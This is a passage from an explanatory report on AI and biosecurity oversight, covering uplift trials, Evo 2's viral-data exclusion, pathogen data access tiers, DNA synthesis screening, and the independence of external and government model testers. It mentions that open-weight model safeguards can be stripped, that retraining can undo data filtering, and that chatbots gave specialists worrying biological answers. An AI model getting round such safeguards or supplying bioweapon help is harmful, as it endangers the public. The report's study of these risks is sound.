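If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 32% of the group would have completed the DNA task instead of 16%. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan despite poor advice were likely more capable than the rest. Bad advice also can't fully explain the lack of uplift, since people without models did about as well on this task. And the reanalysis of DNA assembly doesn't show what held people back in producing the virus, where at most 18% succeeded.

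Revill and Jefferson (2023) take a position between the two camps, arguing that advances in information and communications technology have eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge but not all of it. An online video, for instance, can show a hand movement that a written protocol leaves out. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) examines whether AI lowers the barrier itself or only makes the written part of the work clearer. Results from the DNA task suggest that this difference may matter less than it seems, because many people never got the written part right and so never found out whether their manual skills were good enough.

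Both sides could be right about different tasks. Inexperience mostly just slows a beginner down when they can easily try again and quickly see whether an attempt has worked. A mentor is much harder to replace when a mistake shows up only weeks later or looks the same as several other mistakes. Virologists could help developers sort procedures in this way, which would be more useful than a general opinion on whether tacit knowledge is a barrier.

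### Repeating the trial

A repeat with newer models would show whether better advice leads to more completed tasks. No such trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early November 2026, when Rodriguez and colleagues still wrote of such studies as yet to be done. The original trial's figures are for models that were more than a year old by then.

Luca Righetti, who made the estimates of bioterrorism deaths described earlier, was the trial's other senior author. In a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, he writes that the trial cost $1.9 million. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million. He thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money, since a team of four worked on the trial for over a year. Four leading models came out during the trial, which is the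 timing problem Anthropic had described.

Righetti therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from product releases, and using them to check what the quicker exams indicate. Several models could share one trial, because adding another costs little once the participants are recruited. Between trials, developers would rely for a few months on exams that nobody had recently checked in this way. He considers this tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can still tighten safeguards after release, but not if the release is irreversible.

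Novices are also easier to study than experts. A trial to test whether AI helps expert teams design something new would need participants who are hard to recruit and a way to measure success at work nobody has done before. It would also need closer oversight, because the research could be dangerous. Righetti wants pilot studies to start now.

He also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, and to think ahead about which results should trigger them. Active Site's trial makes the second task easier because it measured a baseline for novices without AI. If a later trial found an uplift of 15 percentage points, that would mean roughly one novice in five could complete the core tasks with a model, compared with about one in 15 without, but a developer would still have to decide whether that was enough to trigger its safeguards.

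## Evo 2 and other downloadable models: expert advice where filters cannot be enforced

A developer can tighten a model's safeguards within days if the model runs on the developer's own servers. Anthropic can retrain a classifier or close an account, and OpenAI can reserve detailed answers for vetted laboratories, because every question passes through the company's computers. An open-weight model runs on the user's machine, so although its developer may publish a filter with it, the user decides whether to run the filter. The developer can't see what people ask, and if a specialist discovers a danger a year later, nobody can recall the copies.

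A downloaded model may still refuse some questions, because training it to refuse changes its parameters, but users can change those parameters too. In 2026 RAND found that many skilled people could remove the safeguards from the open-weight models it tested, and that these models were about as capable as the leading hosted ones.

Specialists who advise on such models therefore say less about filters. They mostly advise on what goes into a model before release, who may have it, and what else could stop an attacker.

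### What Evo 2's developers left out

Evo 2 is a biological design tool, a model trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, to predict or design biological molecules. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, built it with the chip company NVIDIA and several universities. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes how the model was trained to predict the next letter of DNA using 9.3 trillion letters from all domains of life. It can estimate whether a change in a human gene is likely to cause disease, and it can generate long new DNA sequences. The team released the parameters, code and training data in 2025, and *Nature* published the paper in March 2026.

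Evo 2 takes in DNA and produces DNA, so its developers couldn't train it to refuse a request in the way a chatbot does. Instead, they excluded from its training data the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. They kept the viruses that infect bacteria. They wanted to prevent a freely available model from spreading the ability to design viruses that harm people. "We just wanted to be extra careful," Brian Hie, one of the senior authors, told the New York Times (Zimmer, 2026).

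Brixi and colleagues write that they collaborated on the data exclusion and safety tests with experts who had publicly raised concerns about models like Evo 2. The experts, a group of ten that included the legal scholar Doni Bloomfield and the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu, argued in *AI and biosecurity* (2024) that governments should require advanced biological models to be tested for pandemic-scale risks before release. Three of the ten, including Pannu, also co-wrote the Evo 2 paper.

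That gave the specialists more influence than most outside advisers have, but it meant they were no longer independent reviewers of the result. They probably did not propose the exclusion, since the first Evo model had left out the same viruses before their article was published. The paper doesn't distinguish their suggestions from what the team would have done anyway.

### Checking what the model cannot do

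The developers checked the effect of the exclusion in three ways. They first measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a sequence:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of letters in the sequence, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct letter at position i. DNA has four letters, so a model that gives each an equal chance scores 4, and a perfect one scores 1. Evo 2's perplexity was high on the viruses its developers had left out.

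They then compared the model's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. They found no correlation for proteins from viruses that infect humans, although the same method worked well for bacterial and human proteins. Finally, they tried to make the model produce proteins from human viruses, and the results were essentially random.

These results are good evidence about the model as the team released it, but weaker evidence about what other people could turn it into. Brixi and colleagues warn that further training for a specific task may get around the exclusion. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) supports this warning, concluding that leaving out viral data weakens a model but is not a robust safeguard by itself once others can retrain the model.

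A test before release should therefore cover more than the finished model. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that evaluators should account for what a model could plausibly gain from additional biological data. This is more demanding than the Evo 2 team's checks and requires specialists to judge which additions are plausible. The test would also have to happen before the developer releases the parameters, because afterwards the developer can do little about the results.

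### The cost of leaving data out

Excluding viruses from the training data also affects people with good reasons to study them. Evo 2 is of little use to a group that wants to predict how a human virus might escape a vaccine. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, point out in the data chapter of *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that the main way to keep a risky ability out of a model is to exclude large amounts of data, whereas the most competitive AI systems learn from everything available.

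The damage can be fairly limited, however. The study of protein models found that leaving all viral proteins out of the training data largely preserved performance on other proteins. Virologists are affected most, as they are when a chatbot's filter blocks too much, but Evo 2's developers cannot restore the missing knowledge by granting them an exemption.

Developers have also made different choices about which data to exclude. The team behind ESM3, another model for designing proteins, left out viral proteins, while the Evo 2 team kept viruses that infect bacteria. Pannu said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks, so some developers make their best guess. In the New York Times, Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security praised the Evo team's caution because, he said, developers get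 no guidance "from anywhere".

The complaint still applies even though Pannu herself advised the Evo 2 team, because advice to one team doesn't bind or help the next, and a developer without such contacts would have to start again. Pannu and Hanke also propose a way to fill this gap.

### A plan to control new pathogen data

If other people can retrain a model, one remedy is to control the data they would need. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Science, February 2026), Bloomfield, Black and colleagues propose that governments and research funders restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data and leave almost everything else open.

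The Science article has 12 authors. Axios and Newsmax both reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed this framework, but the larger group had endorsed an earlier "entreaty" after a 2025 meeting that marked 50 years since the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. Four of the 12 authors were among them. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, the meeting produced 27 such statements, each supported by at least a tenth of the attendees. The entreaty called for a system of data access control, so the hundred researchers support that principle, but their signatures are not evidence that they agree with the framework's tiers.

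A companion paper, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels, or BDLs:

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biology | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
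| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, persist or escape detection | Checks on the user's identity |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of possible pandemic viruses more dangerous than the natural forms | Screening before any access |

At the two highest levels, researchers would normally work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that had been checked could leave. Researchers in England already study health records this way. For the most hazardous data, a researcher could train a model inside the environment but not remove its parameters, so nobody could publish the model as open-weight.

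The tiers rest on the assumption that a model's abilities depend closely on its training data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues think the most worrying abilities require measurements of what viruses do, because genetic sequences alone are a poor guide to how a virus behaves in a living body. These measurements are expensive and take expertise to produce, so they are easier to control than computing power. But the researchers acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses function from sequences alone. If models can learn enough from sequences, the tiers would need revising. The protein study offers some support for the assumption, since its models needed data on a group of viruses to do well on that group and did not readily generalise from others.

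The proposal also covers only new data. Data already on public servers would stay there, including the sequences that developers such as the Evo 2 team chose to leave out of training. The plan could limit what future models learn, but it can't do much to stop people from retraining current models on data that is already public.

### Who would decide

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write the rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, and an institutional or regional committee would check the classification within a guaranteed time. The Board would review the most worrying experiments itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body.

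The design reflects the authors' criticisms of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and researchers have complained that some decisions look arbitrary and are hard to appeal. NIH biosafety rules bind only institutions that take NIH money. The authors think that a funder is a poor judge of the research it pays for, and that private companies should follow the same rules as universities.

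The Board would give developers the published standard that Pannu says they lack. It would also move the decision from an adviser chosen by one developer to a public body with stated rules. None of the arrangements at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind does this. Writing those rules would be the hard part, because specialists would have to specify the virus families, kinds of measurement and amounts of data at each level. The authors accept that much of this work remains.

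### Open science and poorer laboratories

The obvious objection to restricting data is that biology has gained a great deal from open data. Bloomfield and colleagues agree that it has, and say that restrictions should be narrow and regularly reviewed. In practice, the restrictions may not be narrow. BDL-1 covers new sequences from every virus that infects animals, plants or fungi, so it would apply to a good deal of routine agricultural research, although its controls are light. Jaime Yassif, a former vice president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), considers it an open question how broad such controls should be, including whether they should cover only human pathogens.

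Outbreaks are the hardest case because scientists need to share data on a new virus within hours, just when data on a possible pandemic virus may be most sensitive. The companion paper proposes lifting the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. Someone would still have to declare that the exemption applies, and if that took too long, scientists could not share the data in time.

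Biosecurity rules could exclude researchers who cannot afford to comply. The Science article recommends that governments ensure biosecurity concerns don't shut out researchers "from less wealthy institutions or nations". Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues suggest that Congress pay for a shared research environment, which users' fees could later support, so that small laboratories need not build their own. Even modest fees may keep out the groups the subsidy is meant to help, and Congress has little reason to pay for laboratories in Nairobi or Dhaka. Some of the proposed security methods need specialised hardware that most academics lack, or months of records of how each user types. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues also want other countries to adopt similar rules, which would extend both the protection and the cost of compliance to those countries.

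They also argue that data controls could help open science, because developers could worry less about releasing models openly if the most sensitive data were secure. This is plausible for future models, provided the assumption about data holds.

In *Governance strategies for biological AI*, Lu and Lewis (2025) object more generally to policies that start from dual-use risk. They call this approach reactive and want governments to promote the benefits of biological AI as well, partly through targeted investment. A shared research environment could both reduce risk and promote benefits if it gave poorer laboratories computing power and well-organised data they lack, but their criticism would fully apply if it only added paperwork.

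### Managed access to the tools themselves

A developer can also keep the model on its own servers and decide who may use it, much as OpenAI does with its life-sciences models. This is a bigger change for the university groups that make many of the design tools than for a company that already sells access.

According to Teran, NTI convened two expert groups online in autumn 2024, with more than 50 participants from AI companies, universities and biosecurity organisations. One group discussed safeguards for design tools, and the other how to spot new risks and test models. The first group supported work on recording how someone has used a design tool, so that a company that later receives their DNA order has more evidence of their intentions. It also concluded that screening must go beyond similarity to known pathogens and toxins, and that researchers need ways to judge a molecule by its structure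 or predicted function.

In January 2026 NTI published a fuller plan, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). Six experts commented on it in detail, including Toby Webster of RAND Europe, who also co-wrote the companion paper on data levels. The field is small, so the same specialists often contribute to proposals that look independent.

University researchers have practical reasons to resist managed access. Their careers depend partly on releasing tools that others can freely use. Vetting users and running a service also cost money for as long as the tool is available, and a research grant usually ends sooner. Managed access also cannot recover models that people have already downloaded, including Evo 2.

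### Two questions about AI and biology

Specialists' answers depend heavily on the kind of model they assess. The National Academies' report covers AI tools that work with biological data, so its answer depends largely on whether the right data exist. A summary of its data chapter, *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), explains that biological data are a leading indicator of what such tools will be able to do, and that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. This scarcity suggests limits on what anyone can design for now, and governments can monitor the available data for signs of new capabilities.

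RAND's studies of language models, such as its 2024 planning exercise, started with a person who wants to carry out an attack. Scarce laboratory data matter much less for language models, because they can help a beginner with procedures that scientists published decades ago. The risk depends more on the attacker's skill, whether the model refuses, and the obstacles that remain after the model gives advice. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, lists several of these obstacles, including getting materials and testing the result.

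The Academies' finding about scarce data is therefore little reassurance about chatbots, and RAND's null result from 2024 was no reassurance about design tools. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, the Academies mostly asked about raising the ceiling of harm, while RAND mostly asked about lowering the barriers to entry. A specialist can reasonably worry about the first without worrying about the second. Michael Imperiale, for example, is a microbiologist who doubts that a dangerous virus is easy to produce, yet he co-wrote the Science proposal.

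The division between biological and general models is becoming less useful. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues note that scientists now combine biological models with general reasoning models and AI agents. An agent that can run a design tool for someone who couldn't run it alone makes misuse easier, and may also increase the maximum possible harm. A panel that considers only one kind of model could easily miss this, so developers would do better to ask specialists about the combination.

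### Safeguards outside the model

Much of the protection in RAND's more recent advice works regardless of which model an attacker uses. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises the nine-part strategy. RAND's researchers considered what different kinds of attacker could do at each step from the first idea to a finished weapon, and how each measure would make those steps harder.

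Guerra describes four lines of defence. One limits access to information by putting safeguards on models and vetting users. Another keeps attackers from getting materials, especially synthetic DNA and RNA. The other two are early detection with a quick response, and the ability to identify who was responsible, which may deter an attack.

These measures suit different attackers. A person with little money may fail for lack of information or materials, but a state can probably get both, so RAND relies more on detection and deterrence against states. Detection requires companies to agree, or be forced, to share information about their customers. Someone who uses several models and suppliers may look unremarkable to each company, and only an organisation that sees all the records could notice the pattern.

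Open-weight models make safeguards outside the model more valuable, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a filter on hosted models cuts an attacker's chance of success by 90%, but half of all attackers use an open-weight model with no filter. The overall risk falls by 45%. If a control on materials also stops 90% of the remaining attempts, whichever model the attacker used, the total reduction is 94.5%. If every attacker switches to an open-weight model, the filter has no effect, but the control on materials still removes 90% of the risk.

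### Screening orders for DNA

The best-known control of this kind is screening by companies that make DNA to order. They compare each order with sequences of concern and check that the customer is legitimate. Leading companies formed a consortium in 2009 to do this voluntarily. But a supplier that doesn't screen creates the same problem as a model without a filter, because customers can order from it instead. The Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) warned the White House science office in a June letter that some suppliers may not screen customers thoroughly or keep records of past orders.

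Earlier that month, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI had signed an open letter dated 4 June, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026). They and the other signatories asked Congress to make screening compulsory for suppliers of synthetic DNA and for makers of the machines that produce it. They also want suppliers to keep records, so that investigators can trace an order that passed the first check. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes itself as one of the letter's organisers.

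The AI companies gave up little by signing, because the duties they asked for would fall on another industry. But the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies signed too, along with the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, several former White House biosecurity officials and the head of SecureBio. The signatories call the evidence on AI's present effect on biological threats "genuinely mixed" and say the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. This is probably why people who disagree about tacit knowledge or open-weight models could sign the same text.

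In February, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to require screening. The bill would exempt clearly harmless materials, according to Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation told Fortune (2026) that it was "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial", but it was still moving slowly through Congress that June.

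A law would still leave open what to screen for. CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that checks against lists of known dangers are uneven across the industry and will probably miss some AI-designed agents over time. Like NTI's experts, CSIS recommends screening sequences by what they do, which requires better software and biologists who can judge what the software flags.

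Screening alone may also achieve less than the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected, because they assumed that the most advanced models would stay closed too. The June letter asks only for screening, and capable open-weight models are already available.

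## Who the experts answer to: paid consultants and government institutes

Specialists whom developers hire to test unreleased models usually have to keep the results private. In April 2026, however, some of them talked to The New York Times, whose article *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) draws on more than a dozen chatbot conversations they shared with its reporters.

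David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, tested an unreleased chatbot for an AI company in the summer of 2025. One evening its answers disturbed him so much that he went for a walk to clear his head. The company added some safeguards after his test, but Relman thought they were insufficient. When he described the test to a newspaper, he would not name the chatbot because he had signed a confidentiality agreement, and he asked the newspaper to leave out the details of the chatbot's answers.

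Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, shared some conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini but withheld others that he considered too dangerous. He thinks companies cannot fix a problem unless an expert warns them about it, and he wants them to restrict far more biological information to approved users. Another scientist, who had obtained a worrying answer from a Google product, spoke anonymously because he feared professional reprisal.

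Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all replied that the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Google added that its own biology experts had reviewed Esvelt's conversations with an earlier Gemini model and found the information harmless and publicly available. It also said its newest models would refuse the "more serious" requests, including the anonymous scientist's, so it evidently thought some of the old answers went too far.

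The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. It sensibly withheld the most sensitive material from its article. The article is good evidence that qualified people were worried, but readers cannot use it to judge how dangerous the answers were.

### Who decides when a fix is good enough

Relman's expertise lets him judge whether an answer would help an attacker. Whether the company's fix was adequate also depends on how often the new safeguards fail, how many vaccine researchers they obstruct, and how much risk the public should bear. Neither microbiologists nor company executives have special authority on that last question, and the executives also have a commercial interest in the answer.

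Specialists don't fully agree on how much danger chatbots pose. The New York Times showed chatbot transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins found some of the chatbots' ideas "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought some answers could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could make a virus but worried about experienced people using AI.

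Kuhn and Palacios were both thinking of trained attackers, and the companies' reply about missing detail is weakest for such attackers. The reply that the information is public has a similar weakness. GPT-4 had sometimes saved OpenAI's testers hours of research, so an answer containing only public facts could still save an attacker a lot of work. A specialist with the transcript could estimate how much. Google's biologists may have made that estimate, but the company's published reply gives only their conclusion.

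A disagreement about Claude shows that it can be hard to tell when a fix is complete. Esvelt said that Anthropic had changed Claude's filters to make it refuse to discuss a particular threat to agriculture. The New York Times confirmed the refusal but found that a still-available older version of Claude discussed the subject in detail. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said the company deliberately directs such questions to older models because they are less likely to provide harmful information. Anthropic was still doing something similar that September, when The Irish Times reported that its leading model, Fable, passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

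Anthropic's policy makes sense on average, since a less capable model usually has less information to disclose. Esvelt was concerned about one subject, and the older model apparently had enough information about it to worry a specialist. Anthropic and Esvelt could both be right, and at least other people can test the same product and judge for themselves.

Nobody outside the arrangement knows which chatbot Relman examined. He could report a fault to the developer that hired him, but the developer decided how much to fix. Unlike a building inspector, who can keep a building closed until someone repairs a weak staircase, Relman had no power to delay the chatbot's release.

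### Who chooses and pays the testers

The developer usually chooses its own testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and that some decline. It also says payment never depends on the results.

That rule removes the most direct incentive to please the company. But a consultant may still hope for another contract, and a developer can stop consulting someone without giving a reason. The New York Times reports no case of this, and Relman and Esvelt both criticised the industry in public. Specialists also have some incentive to sound alarmed, since grants and contracts for biosecurity depend partly on people taking the risk seriously. The newspaper describes Esvelt as "something of a Cassandra" in his field, a reference to the mythical prophet whose warnings were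 correct but not believed.

Outsiders can allow for such incentives only if they know who the testers are. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer preferred not to identify the outside organisations it used, while OpenAI named several. If a company withholds the names, nobody else can check whether its testers know biology or also work for its competitors.

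Developers have few experts to choose from, and those experts often move between the organisations that test, study and build models. Steph Guerra worked in the White House science office and then built up the US government's capacity to test AI models for national-security risks. She then moved to RAND, according to RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). Chen Bo Calvin Zhang was at Scale AI when he led the study of novices using language models for biology tasks. He joined OpenAI in June, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

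Such moves are normal in a young field and often useful. Someone who has tested models for a government knows which tests a company could pass without being safe, and can design better ones at the next job. There's no sign that either researcher's work suffered. But a specialist who might later want a job at a developer has a reason to be tactful, and readers may struggle to find a second opinion from someone with no ties to the industry. University professors such as Relman are in a stronger position because their salaries come from elsewhere, though Relman still had to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the model.

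### What a tester may publish

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with testers, so its terms are easier to examine than most developers'. Testers may use their work in non-commercial research and publications if they reveal no confidential information and get OpenAI's written approval first. The company says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause does not limit its reasons for refusing approval.

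Under one excerpt, all output from a model version that the public cannot use is confidential, and so is anything a tester learns from it. This affects biology more than most fields, because specialists often test versions that do not refuse dangerous requests, which OpenAI doesn't release to the public. A tester's findings from such a version therefore stay confidential even after the ordinary product comes out, unless OpenAI agrees otherwise.

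Another excerpt lifts most restrictions after two years, but not those on trade secrets. Someone who tested o3 in early 2025 on those terms could not speak about most of the work until early 2027, when few people would still be interested in what o3 could do.

OpenAI approves some unflattering reports, such as SecureBio's on the gap in GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards. But only OpenAI and the testers know what the company has refused to approve, so the published reports may not be typical.

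OpenAI also set a good precedent for handling advice it rejects. Before releasing its gpt-oss open-weight models in 2025, it estimated how dangerous someone could make them in biology and other fields by training them further. It asked outside assessors to review its methods over several weeks. OpenAI made changes in response to their comments, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it rejected the others.

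A similar record for Relman's test could have listed each weakness he reported, what the company did about it and why it did no more, without quoting any of the model's answers. A company can more easily respond in public to reviewers of a method than to a tester who has found a dangerous output. But an attacker would learn very little from most of the reasons a company might give, such as the burden on legitimate researchers or a planned fix elsewhere.

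### Secrecy and outside checks

The specialists themselves want some secrecy. Scientists who spoke to The New York Times feared that news coverage could help an attacker, though they also hoped it would push companies to improve. Publishing a transcript would spread the dangerous answer and show people which chatbot gave it. Even a precise description of a fix might reveal what the fix missed.

But secrecy protects a company whether it acted on a warning or ignored it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that society should not accept high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". In Relman's case, outsiders currently have to trust either his judgment that the fix was poor or the company's judgment that it was adequate.

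A Microsoft-led team published a study of DNA screening in *Science* in October 2025 but left out the most sensitive data and code. The team gave these to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation that manages access, so the researchers do not decide alone who may check their work. The organisation holds the material in tiers according to how hazardous it is. Applicants must explain who they are and why they need the material, and accept conditions on its use.

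Developers could handle disputed tests in much the same way. Relman's transcripts and the company's account of its fix could go to an outside custodian. A few specialists not chosen by either side could then compare the chatbot's answers before and after the fix, and publish a verdict without disclosing the material. STREAM already allows something similar for the sensitive details of a test.

The arrangement would be harder to run for chatbots than for a finished study. A developer may change its model and filters every few weeks, so the reviewers would need continuing access. They would also come from the same small group of specialists. The main obstacle is probably that the developer would have to show potentially embarrassing results to people it had not chosen.

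### What government institutes add

Government testers do not depend on a developer's fees, and they can draw on secret information. The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was still called the AI Safety Institute when it set up a taskforce with other federal agencies to carry out joint risk assessments and red teaming. According to NIST, the members included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health.

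Some people in these agencies can see intelligence about attackers that outside consultants normally cannot. If they cannot explain a warning because the reason is secret, the company has to take it on trust, and the public has even less information than in Relman's case.

Testing before release also lets a company fix problems before anyone outside can exploit them, as OpenAI did with the seven universal attacks that the UK AI Security Institute found in ChatGPT agent. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses found by the British institute but none found by its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI may have found some that remain secret, so the omission is better evidence of its low public profile than of poor work.

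The British institute also has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. CAISI's whole budget this year is about $15 million, enough for roughly eight laboratory trials like Active Site's if it spent nothing on cybersecurity or its other work.

Both institutes depend on voluntary access. Transformer reports that neither the federal government nor AI companies are legally required to listen to CAISI, and that the British institute has no direct regulatory powers. Developers can therefore decide which versions to share and how long to give testers. The British institute partly makes up for this through its connections, as its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the Prime Minister on AI.

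Government specialists can be independent of the companies but still depend on politicians. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. During such a pause, a government tester who thinks a company's fix is inadequate is no freer to say so publicly than Relman was.

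It's also unclear how much biology the new federal tests will include. In August, the White House finalised voluntary tests that measure models' hacking ability, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). CBS News later reported that the administration had not made the framework public (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Several senior biosecurity experts left the executive branch in 2025 and were not replaced, according to The New York Times, though a White House official said that some staff still worked on biodefence.

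The American centre has continued some of its work under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre. Experts compiled the questions, and evaluators with doctorate-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale ran about 30 models on the test. The models' ratings of how serious a dual-use question was often differed from the experts' ratings, and models usually answered even the questions they classified as dual-use. Scale keeps the questions private so that models cannot learn them in advance. This is useful to a government tester because a published exam soon loses that protection.

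The US government can act against a developer. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. CAISI is part of that department but, according to Transformer, had little influence on the decision, so the officials with the power to stop a release were mostly not the people who had tested the model.

### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced a new body that will work much more closely with AI companies. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) promises £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will start by using AI to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. According to Hindustan Times, the lab is also meant to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but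 the government's list of initial tasks does not include testing models or their safeguards. The AI Security Institute, which does test models, will receive another £120 million.

Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies are not contributing cash. OpenAI is offering £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its models through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic is offering up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. Credits cost a company less than their face value, and the lab can spend them only on the donor's products. The lab will presumably have to pay salaries and laboratory costs from the public money and the philanthropic donations the government hopes to attract.

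The government says the lab will be an independent non-profit, and the arrangement has some advantages. Ministers can fund it without the companies' money, and two rival donors are less likely than one to control its work. The lab will begin with detection and medicine, so unlike a paid tester, it won't have to grade its donors' models.

A conflict could arise later if the lab's scientists learn things about the models' biological capabilities that would justify tighter restrictions. They would then have to decide whether to publish findings that could harm the companies whose models they use every day. Losing access would also disrupt a lab that had built its research around one company's model, and the staff would know this even if the company made no threats.

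A scientific advisory committee, with members from universities, industry and charities, could help protect the lab's independence. The government has promised details later. How much the committee helps will depend on who appoints its members, whether donors' employees can join, whether it publishes its advice, and whether the lab has to respond. The announcement also didn't name a director or give a location, start date or period for spending the £100 million, so it is too early to say how independent the lab will be in practice.

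People already move between the government and the companies involved. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes praise for the lab from Matt Clifford, who leads Anthropic's international affairs and used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser. His praise may well be sincere, but it is little help in judging the lab's independence because Anthropic is a donor.

### What the law requires

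California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers of advanced AI models to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures meant to reduce those risks. When the developer releases a new model, it must also summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

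These are duties to disclose, so a developer could apparently comply by reporting that it had used very little outside help. The law doesn't require evaluators to know any biology. It also lets developers redact published documents for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety. Its protection for people who report dangers covers employees who work on such risks, so it probably excludes outside consultants like Relman.

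The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more, but only of developers that sign it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the code as a voluntary guideline for complying with the EU's AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter commit to having qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models for the most serious risks, including biological weapons. They may skip this step if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they searched early enough but found no qualified evaluator. Because so few specialists are available, some developers may legitimately qualify for the second exception.

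Signatories must also tell the EU's AI Office whether outside input informed their decision to go ahead with a model. A regulator could then ask a company about a warning like Relman's. But the full report goes to the AI Office, not the public, and the code does not oblige the company to do what its evaluators recommend.

A draft American bill, the Great American AI Act, has the same limit. Transformer reports that it would require leading developers to have a licensed outside auditor but would not force them to follow the auditor's recommendations. A company could therefore release a model even after its auditor found the biological safeguards too weak.
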